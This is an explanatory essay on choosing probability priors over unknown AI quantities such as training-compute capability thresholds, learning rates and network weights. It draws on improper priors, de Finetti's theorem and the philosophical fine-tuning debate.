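# Choosing priors over unknown AI parameters and capability thresholds

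## What a prior over an unknown AI quantity is, and how it can fail

A prior is a probability distribution that someone holds over an unknown quantity before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The distribution they hold afterwards is the posterior. Anyone who forecasts or regulates artificial intelligence (AI) needs priors because nobody has yet observed several of the most important quantities in the field. These include the amount of computation needed to train a system with a certain ability, the test score at which a system becomes dangerous, and the best setting for a training run larger than any so far. Many of these quantities have no obvious upper limit, which makes it harder to choose a prior.

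Let T be the training compute at which a stated capability first appears, such as completing a research project of several months without human help. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten, T = 10^x, and argue mostly about the exponent x. Adding 1 to x multiplies the compute by ten, which is one order of magnitude. Better algorithms lower the compute that a capability needs, so T may not be a single number, but we assume for now that it is.

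The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 dates from 2025 and larger runs have probably followed, but its training compute can serve as a reference point. Suppose the capability had not appeared by that point, where x is about 26.7. If the next run were five times larger, it would reach x ≈ 27.4, and the practical question is how likely T is to lie between the two values. Regulators already set thresholds for training compute, and in doing so they are in effect guessing where some T lies. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models targets models whose training took more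 than 10^25 FLOP.

A prior over a continuous quantity is a density, which is a curve p(x) over the possible values. The area under the curve between two values is the probability that the quantity lies between them. The range is the set of values to which the prior gives any probability. The total area must be 1. If a weighting has some other finite area, dividing by that area makes the total 1, and statisticians call the weighting normalisable, or proper. If the area is infinite, division can't make it 1. People sometimes use such a weighting as a prior anyway, and it is called an improper prior.

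Evidence enters through Bayes' rule:

posterior(x) = L(x) p(x) / ∫ L(x) p(x) dx

Here L(x), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if x were the true value. The integral in the denominator is the area under the product of the prior and the likelihood, and dividing by it makes the posterior integrate to 1.

A common proper prior for quantities like T is the log-uniform prior, which gives every order of magnitude within a finite range the same probability. If x can lie anywhere from 26.7 to 36.7, each of the ten orders of magnitude gets a tenth. The next run covers log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7 of an order of magnitude, so the chance that it reaches T is 0.7/10, or 7%.

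### Equal treatment on an endless range

The log-uniform prior owes its appeal to an old rule that alternatives have equal probability for someone who knows of no reason to favour one over the others. John Maynard Keynes named this the principle of indifference in 1921, though he was critical of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes. In the standard example, nothing favours any of a die's six faces, so each gets a probability of 1/6 and an even throw gets 3/6.

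The rule carries over to a continuous quantity as long as the range has two ends. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, use an urn with an unknown share of black balls. The share must lie between 0 and 1, so a density of 1 everywhere has total area 1, and the probability of any interval is just its length. (Which description of the quantity should get the flat density is a separate problem: flat over T is very far from flat over x.)

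A uniform prior over x is impossible if the range has no upper end. Someone who has no idea how hard the capability is may still want one, because any ceiling on x may feel like an invented fact and they may want to treat all values from 26.7 upwards alike. Such a prior would need a constant density c, and its total probability would have to be 1. A density can't be negative, so c is either positive or zero. If c is positive, a stretch of length L has probability c × L, which grows without limit as L increases, so the total is infinite. If c is zero, the total is zero. Philosophers of physics face the same problem when they argue about whether the constants of nature are fine-tuned for life.

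The same problem arises if we count only whole-number exponents. In *The Infinite Lottery*, Norton imagines a machine that draws one ball from an endless supply numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with the same chance ε. The chances must add up to 1, but they add up to infinity if ε is greater than zero and to zero if ε is zero.

That argument relies on an axiom called countable additivity. Under ordinary additivity, when outcomes exclude each other, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities, so the probability of an even throw of the die is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6. Countable additivity extends this rule to infinite lists whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Finite sums are enough to rule out a positive ε, because enough equal shares will always add up to more than 1. The proof needs countable additivity only to rule out ε = 0, which requires adding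 up infinitely many zeros and concluding that the whole list has probability zero. The same applies to the continuous case once we divide the range into intervals of one order of magnitude each.

Not everyone accepts countable additivity. Andrei Kolmogorov included it in the standard theory but called the restriction arbitrary. Bruno de Finetti gave it up to keep the fair draw, so that each number can have probability zero while all of them together have probability 1. The usual defence of the probability axioms is that a person who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, grants that such arguments seem to require countable additivity too, then generalises the betting framework slightly to allow de Finetti's draw. Howson, in *Beyond finite additivity*, defends a much weaker rule that still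 forbids the draw, and leaves open whether to adopt the full axiom. *Uniform Distributions on the Natural Numbers* lists odd results of giving up the axiom, including that a person may pay not to see data.

The dispute hardly matters for T, because de Finetti's solution gives an answer no planner could use. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* points out, it gives each ticket zero probability of winning, so any finite set of tickets also has zero probability. If whole-number exponents replace the tickets, the probability that T lies below 10^28 is zero, and so is the probability that it lies below 10^100 or any other number. Someone who began by claiming to know nothing about T would end up certain that no training run will ever reach it. A more recent proposal in the same entry gives each ticket an infinitesimal chance, greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary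 positive number. A finite set of tickets still has only an infinitesimal chance, which has the same effect as zero when weighed against any finite cost.

### Three troubles that are easy to confuse

Giving weight 1 to every order of magnitude from 5 × 10^26 FLOP upwards produces a prior with no finite total, the problem just described. Suppose someone at an AI company must decide whether costly security measures have to be in place before the next run starts. They need the probability that T lies within that run, which is the run's weight divided by the total weight. The run's weight is 0.7 but the total is infinite, so the prior can't give them a usable probability.

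However high the ceiling is set, the probability assigned to the next run depends on it. The next run gets 7% if the range spans ten orders of magnitude, 0.7% if it spans a hundred, and 0.07% if it spans a thousand, and the figure keeps falling towards zero as the range grows. The weighting can still be used to compare finite stretches, such as one order of magnitude against another, which is part of why statisticians still use improper priors.

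The other reason is that updating on evidence often turns an improper prior into a proper posterior. Suppose someone gives equal weight to every number from minus to plus infinity and then takes one measurement whose errors follow a bell curve. Multiplying the flat weighting by the bell curve gives a bell curve, which has a finite area, so the posterior is a proper distribution. This works only if the integral in the denominator of Bayes' rule is finite. Tak, Ghosh and Ellis (2017), in *How proper are Bayesian models in the astronomical literature?*, call this condition posterior propriety and insist that anyone using an improper prior must prove it case by case.

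Sometimes the posterior cannot be proved proper, because the evidence leaves the prior's infinite weight in place. According to *A Fully Bayesian Approach to Assessment of Model Adequacy in Inverse Problems* (2012), an improper prior on an unknown gives an improper posterior if the data carry no information about that unknown. Informative data can also leave the posterior for T improper. If the capability appears in a run of 10^28 FLOP, T has an upper bound and the flat prior gives a proper posterior. If it does not appear, the run rules out only a finite range of values at the bottom, and the weight above that range is still infinite.

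This failure can also go unnoticed. Tak and his co-authors reproduce a classic demonstration in which two measurements, −10 and 10, each record a separate true value, and the true values come from a bell curve of unknown centre and spread. The prior on the spread is log-uniform with no bounds, so it gives every order of magnitude equal weight. Someone might choose the same kind of prior for T. In this model no data can make the posterior proper, because the total weight near a spread of zero is always infinite. They ran a standard sampling program for 10,000 steps anyway, and the output looked normal even though there was no valid posterior to sample from. The estimates settled around a single peak, and by the usual measure the draws for the centre were worth 8,140 independent ones. With the same prior and a simpler model, in which the measurements come directly from a single bell curve,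 two or more data points give a valid posterior. Whether a prior is safe therefore depends on the model it is used with.

Tak and colleagues reviewed 75 articles that two leading astronomy journals published online between January and mid-October 2017, and found 23 that reported Bayesian analyses without establishing that the posterior was valid. Only three of the 23 clearly used improper priors. The other 20 did not state their priors well enough for a reader to tell, often because they gave a "flat" prior with no range. The survey counts missing checks, so we don't know how many of the results are invalid. In machine learning, *Posterior Impropriety of some Sparse Bayesian Learning Models* (2020) proves that some models in a family designed to pick out a few relevant inputs have no valid posterior under the improper priors used with them.

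A prior can be a valid probability distribution and still have an infinite average. Suppose someone gives probability 1/2 to T falling in the first order of magnitude above 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 1/4 to the next, 1/8 to the one after, and so on without end. The probabilities shrink fast enough to sum to 1, even though the range has no upper limit. But the average value of T is infinite. Each step up halves the probability and multiplies the compute by ten, so it contributes five times as much to the average as the step below it, and the sum grows without limit.

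Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, argue that distributions with an infinite average are neither strange nor pathological. Dividing 1 by a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 produces one. So does the St Petersburg lottery, which pays 2^n dollars with probability 1/2^n. Its expected payoff is infinite, although few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play. The average is infinite if the probability of exceeding a value x falls like 1/x^α as x grows, with α no greater than 1. Chen and Wang cite estimates of α of about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta and 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents. The halving prior over T has an α of about 0.3, well below 1, so its average is also infinite.

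That causes difficulty in a decision where the stakes grow in proportion to T, but not for someone deciding about security before the next run. If the halving prior spreads each step's share evenly over the exponents within it, the chance that a fivefold larger run reaches T is 0.7 × 1/2, or 35%. That figure is open to dispute because it follows directly from the choice to begin with a half, but the planner can still weigh it against the cost of the precautions.

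## Deciding whether the parameter is something one can have a prior over

Before choosing a range or shape for a prior, we have to check that the quantity is defined well enough for a probability over it to mean anything. Newton's gravitational constant G, which fixes how strongly two masses attract each other, can fail this check. Its value is about 6.67 × 10^−11 in metres, kilograms and seconds. If we measure mass in units of 20 million tonnes instead, it is about 1.33, though gravity is no stronger. Barnes (2017), in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*, points out that a change of units can turn G into any positive number, so a prior over G is ill-posed as it stands. The probability that G lies between 1 and 2, for example, is undefined until we specify the units.

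Physicists can define units from physical constants. In Planck units, the gravitational constant G, the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant all equal 1, so it no longer makes sense to ask what G might have been. But the electron's mass is then a pure number, a fraction of the Planck mass, and changing that fraction would give a physically different universe, not just a rescaled version of this one.

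The other repair is to name an experiment. In Henry Cavendish's apparatus, a rod with a small mass at each end hangs from a thin wire. The experimenter brings two larger masses close to the small ones and measures the angle through which the rod turns. Newton's theory converts that angle, together with the masses, the lengths and the time the rod takes to swing, into a value for G. A prior over G then amounts to a prior over the angle, which is the same in every system of units. (Barnes also uses the apparatus to argue that G has an upper limit.)

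Barnes concludes that constants have no "theory-independent" existence, though he adds that the bare measurement does. Anyone can record how far the rod turns without having heard of Newton, but they need Newton's theory to calculate G from that angle. Several of the quantities that people forecast in AI also depend on a theory in this way, and it takes some work to identify the measurement behind each one.

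### Learning rates

During training, an optimiser adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its error, or loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the steps. In gradient descent, the simplest method, each step subtracts η times the gradient (the slope of the loss at the current weights) from the weights. Training is slow if η is too small and becomes unstable if it is too large. Trying many values at full scale is too expensive, so developers need some expectation about the best value before a large run starts.

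The probability that the best learning rate for the next frontier model is above 3 × 10^−4 depends partly on the optimiser. Two common ones are AdamW and the newer Muon. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes adapting an AdamW rate for Muon by multiplying it by 0.2 times the square root of the weight matrix's larger dimension. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that factor is 12.8, so 3 × 10^−4 under AdamW corresponds to about 3.8 × 10^−3 under Muon.

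The best learning rate also depends on the batch size, which is how much data the optimiser processes before each step. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) derive a square-root rule under which a batch four times as large needs twice the learning rate. When they scaled the rate by this rule, the best base learning rate stayed the same across batch sizes, but it drifted when they didn't.

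The best learning rate also depends on the length of training, but published rules differ on how much. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports runs of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps in which smaller rates worked better for longer training. It proposes a cube-root rule, under which a run eight times as long would need half the rate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use a square root here too, which would divide the rate by 2.8. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), Zhou, Xing and colleagues fitted a formula to models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters and found that the best rate scales as N^−0.22 × D^−0.35, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. The exponent on D is close to that of the cube-root rule. Some of the disagreement may come from other changes each team made, since Mlodozeniec and colleagues rescale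 several other settings at the same time.

The dependence on width, the number of units in each layer, has received the most study. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that under the standard parametrisation, where one learning rate applies to every weight, the size of an update relative to the weights changes as the network gets wider. Developers then have to search for the best rate again at each new size. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced the maximal update parametrisation (μP), which scales the initial weights and the learning rates by fixed powers of the width, so that a developer can tune the rate on a narrow network and use it on a wide one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proves that this works for a simplified class of networks whose layers only multiply and add. As the width grows, the best rate approaches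 a positive constant under μP but approaches zero under the standard parametrisation. The scaling also depends on the optimiser, as μP leaves the rate unchanged for gradient descent but divides it by the width for Adam, on which AdamW builds.

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about treating the μP learning rate as the natural form of the parameter. Once someone has fitted a formula for how the best rate changes with size, they can always redefine the rate so that its best value looks constant. For example, if the best η falls as 1/√n with width n, then the best value of η√n is constant, but the redefinition adds no new information. Kalra and Barkeshli therefore compare parametrisations by how well a simple formula predicts the loss, whether an error in the predicted rate raises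 the loss more or less as networks grow, and how low the loss gets at large scale.

Researchers still disagree about how well μP works and why. Kalra and Barkeshli tried all 16 combinations of its four differences from the standard parametrisation and traced nearly all the benefit to one of them, a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, which turns each token (piece of text) into a list of numbers. Zhou and colleagues trained models of 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and got better results from their fitted formula than from μP. However, Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that their extension of μP carried settings over to a run with about 600 times the compute. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers also disagree about whether learning rates carry over to deeper networks.

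Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, the learning rate η transfers between model sizes mainly because of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step by an amount that depends on a setting λ. With AdamW, the size of each update relative to the weights settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ), so doubling η and halving λ leaves it unchanged. A prior over η is therefore incomplete without λ, much as a prior over the gravitational constant G is incomplete without units.

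Even with all of this fixed, people can mean different things by a prior over the learning rate. They may mean a prior over the rate a developer chose, which is a past fact recorded in a configuration file. The relevant evidence is then about industry habits. For example, Kosson and colleagues note that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest its developers used μP. The chosen rate may be far from the best one, since developers copy settings that worked before.

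The best learning rate η for a run is defined only for a stated training configuration and a stated measure of success. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reserve "hyperparameter" for settings whose best value they want to find, and put the number of parameters, the amount of data and the batch size under "training configuration". For a given configuration, the best rate is the one that gives the lowest final loss. Kalra and Barkeshli plot final loss against log η because the curve is lopsided in η itself, rising sharply above the best rate and gradually below it.

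A planner must also decide which rates to try, and that list need not express a belief. Zhou and colleagues tried seven values between 8 × 10^−5 and 2 × 10^−3. They plainly didn't assume that the best rate was one of the seven, because they fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point as the best rate, wherever it fell. A prior built from the list alone would give no probability to the values in between, such as 2 × 10^−4. A developer who is almost sure that the best rate is near 5 × 10^−4 still has reason to try 2 × 10^−3, since the parabola needs points on both sides. They may also leave out a plausible value to save money. A published search range is therefore weak evidence of what the researchers expected, and anyone who borrows it as a prior should check that it matches their own beliefs.

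### Network weights

The problem is harder to fix for a network's weights, because many different settings of the weights produce exactly the same behaviour. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Multiplying all the weights going into a layer of ReLUs by a positive number a also multiplies the layer's output by a. If we then divide the next layer's weights by a, the network computes the same function as before with different weights.

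The smallest example has two positive weights, u and v, and a positive input z. The output is uvz, so only the product c = uv affects what the network does. The pairs (2, 3), (1, 6) and (600, 0.01) all give the same function. Suppose we put a flat prior on u and v in a square where each runs from 0 to L. To find how much of it goes to functions with a product between c and c + δ, for some small δ, we add up thin vertical strips. At a given u, the second weight must lie between c/u and (c + δ)/u, so the strip has height δ/u. Since v can't exceed L, u must be at least c/L. The area is therefore

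∫ from c/L to L of (δ/u) du = δ ln(L²/c)

For c = 1 the area is 4.6δ if L is 10 and 13.8δ if L is 1,000, and it grows without limit as L does. If the weights are unbounded, even a narrow band of functions has infinite area, so the flat measure cannot be normalised. If we instead start with a finite square and enlarge it, the band's share of the total area shrinks towards zero, because the square's area is L², which grows much faster than the logarithm. The flat prior over compute in the previous section failed in the same way.

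A square of fixed size does give a proper prior, but that prior favors networks with small outputs, even though it may seem to treat all networks alike. The density of the product c is ln(L²/c)/L², which is highest for small c. The product can be anything from 0 to L², and it has a 33% chance of falling in the bottom tenth of that range for any L.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved the general result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and explained how it extends to deeper ones. At the time, many researchers believed that trained networks do well on new data when they are in a "flat minimum", a large region of weight space where the loss is about equally low. Dinh and colleagues applied the rescaling to a small cube of weights around a trained network. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, rescaling can make the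 cube arbitrarily large. If the numbers are equal, the cube keeps its volume, but repeated rescaling produces infinitely many non-overlapping copies, so their total volume is infinite. Every minimum is therefore infinitely large on this measure, except in the degenerate case where a layer's weights are all zero, so the measure can't explain why some minima are better than others.

Researchers have since found ways around this problem when measuring volume in weight space. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure volume using the distribution from which developers draw a network's weights before training, usually a bell curve centred on zero. Its total probability is 1, so every region has a finite share. They also found infinite flat volumes in practice, for a simpler reason than rescaling. Some pixels were never used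 in their set of handwritten digits, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without effect.

Scherlis and Belrose define a region around a trained network by behaviour. It contains nearby weight settings whose predictions differ from the trained network's by less than a small amount on a sample of inputs. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that a random draw of initial weights would land in the region with a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The accuracy of this figure is unclear, as they acknowledge. Their simpler estimator will almost always be too low by millions of orders of magnitude, and their improved one raises the estimates by an unknown part of that gap. The figure also leaves out distant settings that behave the same way. The probability is still of something definite, because a researcher could in principle draw the weights and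 compare the predictions.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, accept that the full volumes are infinite and compare local ones. They estimate a trained network's volume by moving away from it in 500 random directions and measuring how far they can go in each before the loss passes a threshold. They treat only the ratios between volumes as informative. In small image-recognition tasks, networks trained with some wrong labels had smaller volumes than networks trained on clean data. When they measured loss on a small dataset, networks trained on that dataset had larger volumes than networks trained on more data, even though the latter did better on new images. A larger volume may make a network easier to find without making it better. Arguments that count how many possible networks would have dangerous goals also need a measure over networks, and they depend just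 as much on which measure is chosen.

### Training compute

So far we have assumed that T, the compute threshold for a capability, is a single number, but T falls as algorithms improve. For that reason, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) says that regulators might have to lower a fixed threshold such as the European Union's 10^25 FLOP over time, although it also lists reasons for raising it.

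Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve T, the compute a capability needs, every year. If T was 10^28 FLOP in 2025, it would be 5 × 10^27 in 2026 and 2.5 × 10^27 in 2027. Two forecasters who give 10% and 40% chances that T is below 5 × 10^27 FLOP may not disagree if one is thinking of this year's methods and the other of next year's.

Effective compute is meant to remove this ambiguity. It is the amount of compute a run would have needed to do as well with the algorithms of a reference date. If the compute needed halves every year and the reference date is 2025, a run of 10^27 FLOP in 2027 has an effective compute of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, and the threshold stays at 10^28 FLOP every year. With 2023 as the reference date, the same threshold is 4 × 10^28 FLOP. A prior over effective compute is therefore not well defined without a reference date, just as a prior over G is not well defined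 without units.

Even with a reference date, effective compute assumes, perhaps falsely, that algorithmic progress is one multiplier that applies to every run and every ability. If a new method helps with programming and does nothing for persuasion, the two abilities need different multipliers. The methods of 2023 might also have been unable to produce the capability at any scale, in which case the threshold doesn't exist in 2023 terms. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure.

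Raw compute is also poorly defined, because there is no standard way to measure it. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, the main training run. The EU's AI Act also counts the compute developers use to improve the model afterwards and to generate artificial training data. In the cases Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024, the later stages usually added about 1% to the count and at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. But according to estimates they cite, improving a model after pre-training can raise its abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, which is 0.7 to 1.3 orders of magnitude. On the previous section's log-uniform prior over ten orders of magnitude, that increase covers 7 to 13 percentage points of probability, at least as much as moving to the next training run, which is five times larger. So anyone stating a prior over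 T has to say whether the model gets these improvements before testing.

### Priors over parameters and priors over predictions

Requiring a parameter to have physical significance before it can have a meaningful prior rules out too much. A parameter has physical significance if it stands for something in the world that doesn't change when we describe it differently. G without units fails this test, as do a learning rate without a configuration, a compute threshold without a date, and individual weights. The requirement does stop people from attaching precise probabilities to arbitrary numbers. However, developers put a normal distribution over the weights of a ReLU network each time they start a training run, even though no single weight has a meaning of its own, and the result is a well-defined distribution over how untrained networks behave.

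Bruno de Finetti offered another way of looking at it. He thought that probabilities should concern events that people can observe and bet on, and in the 1930s he proved a theorem that explains where priors over parameters fit in. Imagine a developer comparing two learning rates, A and B. She trains a small model with each, records whether A did better, and repeats the comparison with new random starting weights as often as she likes. Suppose she thinks the order of the results carries no information, so that "A wins, then B wins" is as likely as "B wins, then A wins", and likewise for longer sequences. Statisticians call such a sequence exchangeable. De Finetti's representation theorem states that her probabilities must then match those of someone who believes in an unknown win rate θ and has a prior p(θ) over it. For any particular sequence of n comparisons in which A wins k times,

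probability = ∫ from 0 to 1 of θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) p(θ) dθ

(The theorem also covers priors that have no density, such as one that gives all its probability to a single value.)

The prior over θ summarises her expectations about the results, so she doesn't have to assume that θ exists. Her expectations only need to be consistent and not depend on the order of the results. If p(θ) is flat, she expects A to win both of the first two comparisons with probability 1/3. If she is certain that θ is 1/2, the probability is 1/4. The two priors differ because they lead to different bets. She could also express the flat prior in terms of the odds θ/(1 − θ), which run from zero to infinity. The density would look quite different, but the probability of two wins would still be 1/3.

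The theorem covers less than people sometimes claim. It requires a sequence that could go on forever, and it can fail for short ones. Suppose two balls are drawn without replacement from an urn with one black and one white ball. The two possible orders are equally likely, but the chance of drawing two blacks is zero. No prior over θ gives both that zero chance and a 1/2 chance of black on the first draw. More importantly for AI, a capability appears for the first time only once, so T doesn't come from a long series of similar cases. The theorem suits repeated training runs quite well, but it doesn't prove that a prior over T is legitimate.

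The general idea holds without the theorem, and Barnes's argument supports it. For a theory with an unknown constant, the probability of the data is an average over the constant's possible values, weighted by the prior. This average is the integral in the denominator of Bayes' rule. Without a usable prior, the theory makes no predictions because it gives no probabilities for any data, and Barnes concludes that nobody could test it.

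For the learning rate, this approach replaces the claim that η is probably above 3 × 10^−4 with the claim that, in a stated configuration, 10^−3 will probably give a lower final loss than 10^−4. For the weights, it replaces probabilities for regions of weight space with probabilities for the outputs of a randomly drawn network. Two different priors over weights that lead to the same distribution over outputs are then equivalent for that purpose. For compute, it uses the probability that a given run in a given year will pass a given test.

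A list of predictions can leave out something important about the parameter. The rescaled ReLU networks, for example, give identical outputs, so a prior over outputs treats them as one. But Dinh and colleagues also showed that rescaling changes the gradient, so the same further training step would affect two such networks differently. Someone who cares about how easily a safety measure can be trained away would be wrong to ignore that. The planner can add behaviour after further training to the list, but no restatement is complete in itself, so they have to know what they want the prior for.

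### Restating the prior as probabilities of outcomes

The practical rule is to restate the prior as probabilities of observable outcomes before arguing about its range or shape. This means naming the system, the conditions and the result that would count, then working out the probability the prior assigns to that result. If changing the units, the reference date or the parametrisation alters that probability, the prior still depends on something unstated. If nobody can name an outcome whose probability depends on the parameter, there is no point in having a prior over it.

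Applying the rule to the calculation for the next training run shows that the calculation leaves out the run's date. The log-uniform prior ran from 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^36 FLOP and gave a 7% chance that a fivefold larger run would reach T. Restated, the claim is that a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP has a 7% chance of producing a model that passes a stated test. (Choosing the test is also hard, because many AI milestones have vague definitions.) That chance depends on when the run takes place. Suppose it takes place in 2026, the prior refers to the algorithms of 2025, and progress halves the compute requirement each year. The run then has an effective compute of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the prior's lower bound, and the chance is 10%.

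Moving the reference date to 2023 multiplies every figure by four. The range becomes 2 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^37, the run counts as 2 × 10^28, and the chance stays at 10%, as it should. The difference between 7% and 10%, by contrast, comes from a question about the world that the original statement of the prior left open, namely whether the next run will use better methods than the last one.

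## Limiting the range of possible values

In the calculation for the next training run, we assumed that T was between 5 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^36 FLOP. The lower bound comes from a past run. We chose the upper bound only to make the range ten orders of magnitude wide, and a different choice would have given a different answer. Philosophers of physics have faced almost the same problem in a long dispute over whether the existence of life calls for an explanation.

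Physicists have to measure the constants of nature because no theory predicts them, and life seems to depend delicately on several of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning*, if the strong nuclear force had been more than about 50% stronger relative to electromagnetism, almost all hydrogen would have burned in the very early universe. Some people conclude that a universe with life was very improbable, then argue for a designer or a vast number of other universes. Only the first step, from a narrow range to a low probability, matters here.

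### The normalisability objection

McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine‐Tuning Argument*, deny that the narrow range gives any probability. Pruss (2003), in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, restates their argument with an invented constant K, which has a measured value of 12.4 and permits life only between 8.0 and 20.2. If K could not exceed 1,000,000 and all values were equally likely, the chance of a life-permitting value would be 12.2/1,000,000, or about 1 in 82,000. If instead the laws of physics make sense for every positive K, a prior that treats all those values alike fails as the flat prior over T's exponent did, because its total is either infinite or zero. The interval from 8.0 to 20.2 then cannot be assigned even a low probability.

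One might try to avoid this by putting an upper limit L on K and letting L grow. The chance of a life-permitting value is then 12.2/L, which shrinks towards zero, so life looks as improbable as anything could be. McGrew and her co-authors answer with what Pruss calls the coarse-tuning objection. Suppose physicists found that life could exist for any K between 0.0000000001 and 10,000,000,000. Nobody would be amazed that K fell in such a wide range. Yet the chance would still shrink to zero as L grows, so the argument for a designer would be exactly as strong as it is for the narrow range, and if it is worthless in one case it is worthless in both.

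A planner could make the same mistake about T. Suppose she reasons that T could lie anywhere on an endless range, so the chance that the next run reaches it is practically zero and the security measures can wait. This reasoning should not reassure her, because it ignores the size of the run. It would apply equally if the next run were 10^100 times larger than the last one instead of five times larger.

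Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005) argue in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning* that calling the actual value of a constant improbable requires saying what other values were possible. They consider several meanings of "possible". If it means free of logical contradiction, the constant could have been any real number. The life-permitting interval has a finite length and the real line is infinitely long, so the interval's probability is zero. That seems to make life impossible, when the fine-tuning argument was only meant to show that it is improbable.

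Colyvan and colleagues give two answers to the objection that events with zero probability do happen. First, every finite interval has zero probability, however large it is, so the life-permitting interval is no more improbable than any other finite interval. Second, Bayes' rule stops working, because updating on an observation means dividing by its probability, which is zero.

If "possible" is narrowed to mean consistent with the actual laws and constants, only the actual values are possible and their probability is 1. The fine-tuning argument needs a range that is finite but still much wider than the life-permitting part. Colyvan and his co-authors can find no natural sense of possibility that gives such a range, so someone has to choose it by hand. They remark that this choice itself seems to need fine-tuning.

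The same extremes exist for T. Any positive number is logically possible, but given the facts about a particular training method, presumably only one value is, if the method can produce the capability at all. A useful range has to reflect what the forecaster knows. The forecaster has an advantage over the philosopher here, because nobody knows T, so a prior over it can express ordinary uncertainty. We already know that the universe permits life, so anyone who calls this improbable has to ask what they would have expected without that knowledge.

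### Restricting the range to what we can work out

The philosopher Robin Collins keeps the flat prior but narrows the range. In *The Teleological Argument* (2009), he compares the life-permitting values only with the values for which physicists can determine whether life would be possible, a range he calls the "epistemically illuminated" region. Craig, who also defends the design argument, quotes Collins's justification in *A Fatal Objection to the Fine-Tuning Argument?* (2023), which is that scientists always test hypotheses on the cases they can observe. For example, a long trial of a vitamin may enrol only doctors and nurses at certain hospitals because researchers can keep track of them for years. This is legitimate unless there is reason to think that doctors and nurses respond differently from other people.

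Both sides of the dispute discuss an example from the philosopher John Leslie. A bullet hits a single fly in the middle of a large bare patch of wall. This suggests that a marksman fired it, even if flies cover the rest of the wall so thickly that a bullet fired there would be sure to hit one. Colyvan and colleagues reply that someone still has to specify the size of the patch, since the probability depends on it.

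Collins's region also grows as physicists work out the consequences of more values. Wallis (2011), in *Robin Collins' restricted principle of indifference*, points out that if the life-permitting range stays fixed, the probability of life falls as the region grows. With the invented constant K, the probability is 1.2% if physicists can calculate up to 1,000 and about 0.001% if they can calculate up to 1,000,000. It would be zero if they understood the whole infinite range. Insisting on a positive probability at that point would mean that the figure falls with every advance in knowledge until the last one, when it jumps back up.

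Collins is willing to accept the probability of zero. Craig reports that Collins finds it stranger to say that the argument gets stronger each time the range widens and then loses all its force when the range becomes infinite. That position may be reasonable for someone who only wants to show that chance is a bad explanation of life, but it is no use to a planner who needs to weigh a probability against the cost of precautions.

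Collins's rule has a more basic problem when applied to T. We can determine whether the capability appears mostly at amounts of compute that developers have already used, and it did not appear at those amounts. The illuminated region would then be the one part of the scale where we know T does not lie. Forecasters can extend the region somewhat by extrapolating test scores, but only as far as they trust the trend. The comparison with the vitamin trial also fails, because the runs we can study are the small ones, and we have every reason to think that small runs produce different results from large ones.

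### Taking the limit from the theory

Barnes wants a constant's range of possible values to come from the theory that contains it. In modern physics, he uses the Planck scale to set the limit. The Planck mass is about 2.2 × 10^−8 kilograms, which is enormous for a single particle. If we naively combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, a particle that heavy would be smaller than its own black hole. Barnes ends the range at this mass because he takes the result as a sign that we can't trust our present theories there, not as a description of what would really happen.

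This gives finite ranges for the two constants he regards as both fundamental and dependent on units, namely the density of dark energy and the strength of the Higgs field, which gives elementary particles their masses. With a flat prior over the square of the Higgs value, from zero to the Planck scale, the probability that the value permits life is about 10^−33.

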